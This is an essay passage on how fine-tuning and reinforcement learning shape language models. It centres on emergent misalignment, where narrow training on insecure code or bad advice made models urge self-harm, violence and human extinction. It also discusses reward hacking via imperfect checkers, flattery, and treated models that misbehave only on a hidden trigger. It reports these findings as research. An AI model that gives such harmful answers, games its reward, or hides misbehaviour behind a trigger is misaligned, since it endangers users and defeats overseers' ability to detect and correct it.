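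In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights attempted about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, it could learn at most about 320,000 bits. Training only a rank-1 adapter for the whole model, with 3 million weights, worked as well as training all 8 billion. This fits a later finding in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) that adapters can store at least 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter had room for 6 million bits, far more than the model could learn from its attempts.

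*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used far smaller adapters. With only 13 adjustable numbers (208 bits), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%. The researchers suggest that a model trained by imitation wastes space on the irrelevant details of each solution, while a reward identifies what matters.

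The gain on school maths may be partly an artefact, because the same model scored 88% in another of the paper's tests without any training. But the adapter also helped with harder problems, raising the average score across six sets of maths problems from 40% to 50%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55%.

A maths course would not fit in 208 bits. The researchers think the model already knew the mathematics and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics, and a model from another family improved much less with so few adjustable numbers.

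Natural selection also gets little information from a lot of activity, at most one bit per animal if half of them survive to breed. But reinforcement learning can make far more attempts in the same time. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, which could supply up to 5.3 million bits. Even at the upper bound of 600 bits per generation, our ancestors would have needed about 8,800 generations, or 177,000 years, to gain as much. DeepSeek's model also began with everything it had learned from text, so training could use those bits to select among abilities it already had.

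These figures are maximums, and they don't apply to every kind of training. Developers can give partial credit, and a learner that also predicts what it will observe could get much more information from each attempt. One bit about whether a program works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. Reinforcement learning gets less feedback than pre-training, but it can still change a model's behaviour a great deal.

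### Reaching a concept without locating it

Fine-tuning doesn't face the access limit that genes do, because it begins after the network has learned its concepts, and the trainer doesn't have to know where they are. If strengthening a concept would make the desired answers more likely, training tends to strengthen it, wherever it is in the network.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use this difference to criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between AI training and evolution. They argue that adjusting every weight directly forces behaviour to match the training data much more closely than selection can. They compare AI training to a child's upbringing. A child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

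But a trainer supplies examples rather than concepts, and several concepts may fit the same examples. Suppose training can turn two dials to make a model write insecure code. The narrow dial affects only code, while the broad dial makes the model malicious in everything it does. One turn of the narrow dial moves the model's code 1 unit towards the training examples, and one turn of the broad dial moves it 3.

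Each turn of the broad dial has three times the effect of a turn of the other dial. Gradient descent turns each dial in proportion to its effect, so it also turns the broad dial three times as far. The broad dial therefore produces nine times as much change as the other, or 9/10 of the total. The model will then be malicious in conversations unrelated to code, although the trainer never asked for this.

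The result depends on how many narrow dials there are. With *m* of them, each with an effect of 1, the broad dial's share is

9 / (9 + *m*).

With 81 narrow dials, its share falls to 1/10. The numbers are invented, but they show how training could strengthen a concept that nobody chose, and why having more weights to adjust might prevent this.

### Emergent misalignment

Something like this happens in real models. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws but did not mention them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence for making quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this *emergent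 misalignment*.

Other kinds of training also cause emergent misalignment, including fine-tuning on bad medical advice and rewarding a model for cheating on harmless tasks. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues) reports that training a model to stop refusing requests in a single area can also cause it.

Researchers at OpenAI traced the effect in GPT-4o to an internal feature for a misaligned persona. The feature existed before the fine-tuning, and turning it up or down made the model behave worse or better. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, looked for something similar in Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. They subtracted the network's average activity during acceptable answers from its average activity during misaligned ones to get a pattern of activity they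 could add to a model or remove from it.

Adding the pattern to another model that shared only its pre-training with the first made 2.8% of that model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random patterns. Removing the pattern from a model that had trained on bad advice reduced its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour, but the pattern can't be the only cause, because about half of the misaligned answers remained.

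Very small changes to the weights can be enough. Drake and Eberstadt trained LoRA adapters of different ranks on the insecure code. They asked the resulting models the eight general questions Betley and colleagues had used and counted the answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

| What training could change | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
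| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| All the weights | 0.3% |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has no room for a separate solution to the coding task, so training uses the persona the model already has. A larger adapter, on their account, has room for a solution that affects only code.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The adapter figures come from one training run at each rank, and the pattern didn't appear in versions of the model with 7 or 14 billion weights. The larger adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause. After training on bad medical advice, the 32-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time, even when training could change every weight. The advice may activate the persona much more strongly than the insecure code does,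 because the advice is openly harmful and the code gives no sign of harmful intent. Similarly, making the broad dial's effect ten times as large would raise its share to 92%, even with 81 narrow dials.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a solution that fits the narrow task equally well without the wider damage. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell while a model trained on risky financial advice, but no schedule clearly improved its behaviour elsewhere without fitting the training data less well. However, they used only LoRA, and Drake and Eberstadt found such a solution for insecure code by training all the weights.

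Zhang and colleagues also found that a network's activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly, explaining 20% to 50% of the variation. Pre-training and earlier fine-tuning therefore seem to influence how far the damage spreads, even though the trainer chooses only the new examples.

### How well the persona explains it

The bad behaviour varies more than it would if fine-tuning only strengthened a single malicious persona. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. The researchers excluded test questions from the area a model had trained on. Training comparison models on good answers to the same requests caused almost no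 misalignment, so the content of the bad answers must have mattered.

Zhang and colleagues got a less clear result when they fine-tuned models on answers people posted on a chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the highest-rated ones, to a lesser degree. Some of the effect may therefore come from models losing their earlier safety training, which could happen without any harmful concept becoming stronger.

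The effect is also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this apparent realignment depended on the lengths of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested. Some researchers attribute it to a persona, others to an intention or context that the model infers from its training data, and others to the training process itself. On any of these accounts, training on a narrow set of examples changed behaviour far outside their subject, and nobody had to find the relevant concepts in the network first, as genes would have to. Training can evidently act on learned concepts, though not always the ones the trainer had in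 mind.

Most of these experiments count bad answers, which are not the same as motives. A model that praises violence in answer to an open question may have no lasting goal that it would plan to achieve. The experiments are better evidence about which concepts training can strengthen than about a model's motives.

### Direct control and imperfect rewards

Barnett and colleagues are right that developers can influence a network's learned concepts more directly than selection can influence an animal's. Their example of the child also shows when this is likely to work well. The child hears the same opinion about lending from everyone, in many situations, which is exactly the opinion the parents want to pass on. A developer's data may cover the important situations less thoroughly, and the reward may differ from what the developer wants.

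Suppose a developer wants a model to solve problems correctly, and an automatic checker gives the reward. A model would do well in training if its motive were either to solve the problem or to produce whatever the checker will accept. A checker that never made a mistake would reward both motives equally, as with the button and the lamp. But if the checker wrongly accepts one faulty answer in every thousand attempts, 5.3 million attempts will include 5,300 cases in which a model could earn a reward without solving the problem, and in those cases training favours the wrong motive. More feedback would therefore favour the wrong motive more often unless the developer also improved the checker.

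Feedback can cause this problem even when storage and access are adequate. The network may have a good concept of a correct solution, and gradient descent may be able to strengthen it, but the reward doesn't always favour it. Barnett and colleagues themselves consider flattery and the exploitation of faulty rewards among the most plausible risks from AI. They expect developers to reduce such problems by releasing models, observing what goes wrong and correcting it, and they point out that language models have become much easier to control in this way.

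This is a real advantage over selection, which can't correct mistakes so deliberately. But it works only for faults that developers can see. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some treatments for emergent misalignment hide it instead of removing it. The treated models pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

Knowing which concept is responsible doesn't guarantee that we can fix the misalignment either. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice while steering its activity away from the misaligned pattern. The steering raised the share of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28%, and from 24% to 50% in the version with 7 billion weights. Steering away from random patterns caused no such rise.

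*Inoculation* worked better. In this method, developers add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour to the training examples. If the instruction already accounts for the insecure code, training should change the model's general character less. In Drake and Eberstadt's test with a rank-32 adapter, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero.

### Whether a bottleneck would help

A small genome may be useful because it favours simple solutions. Shuvaev and colleagues express the trade-off as minimising

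*J* = *E*₀ + λ*H*,

where *E*₀ is a network's error before it learns anything, *H* is the amount of information in its genome, and λ determines how much each bit counts against it. Without such a bottleneck, AI training might produce more odd solutions like the tumbling of their uncompressed runners.

Large networks still have some pressure towards simplicity. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, so its solution must be simpler than its size suggests. A language model is also too small to store all its training text, so it does better by finding general patterns. Fine-tuning usually uses much less data, which the model has plenty of room to store, so we might expect fine-tuning to benefit most from an artificial bottleneck.

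A low-rank adapter is this kind of bottleneck, yet in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with insecure code, the tightest adapter produced the most misalignment. The reason may be that an adapter limits something different from what a genome limits. A genome has to contain the instructions for building a brain, so a complicated character would take up a lot of its space. An adapter only has to describe a change to a network that already contains many characters. If the network has learned from millions of pages how malicious people talk, a very small change can be enough to bring that character out.

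Simplicity therefore favours whatever is easiest to specify from the starting point. For the simulated runner that was an ordinary gait, and for the model that learned to write insecure code it may have been a malicious character. Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that a small genome helped to make people kind also depends on the starting point, because it requires real friendliness to have been a smaller change to our ancestors' brains than full instructions for faking it.

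The same reasoning suggests that a bottleneck could help if the training examples showed good conduct. We could test this by training adapters of different ranks on a narrow set of honest answers, perhaps about car repairs, and checking whether the models became more honest about other things. If small adapters generalize good conduct as readily as bad, rank 1 should produce the largest improvement.
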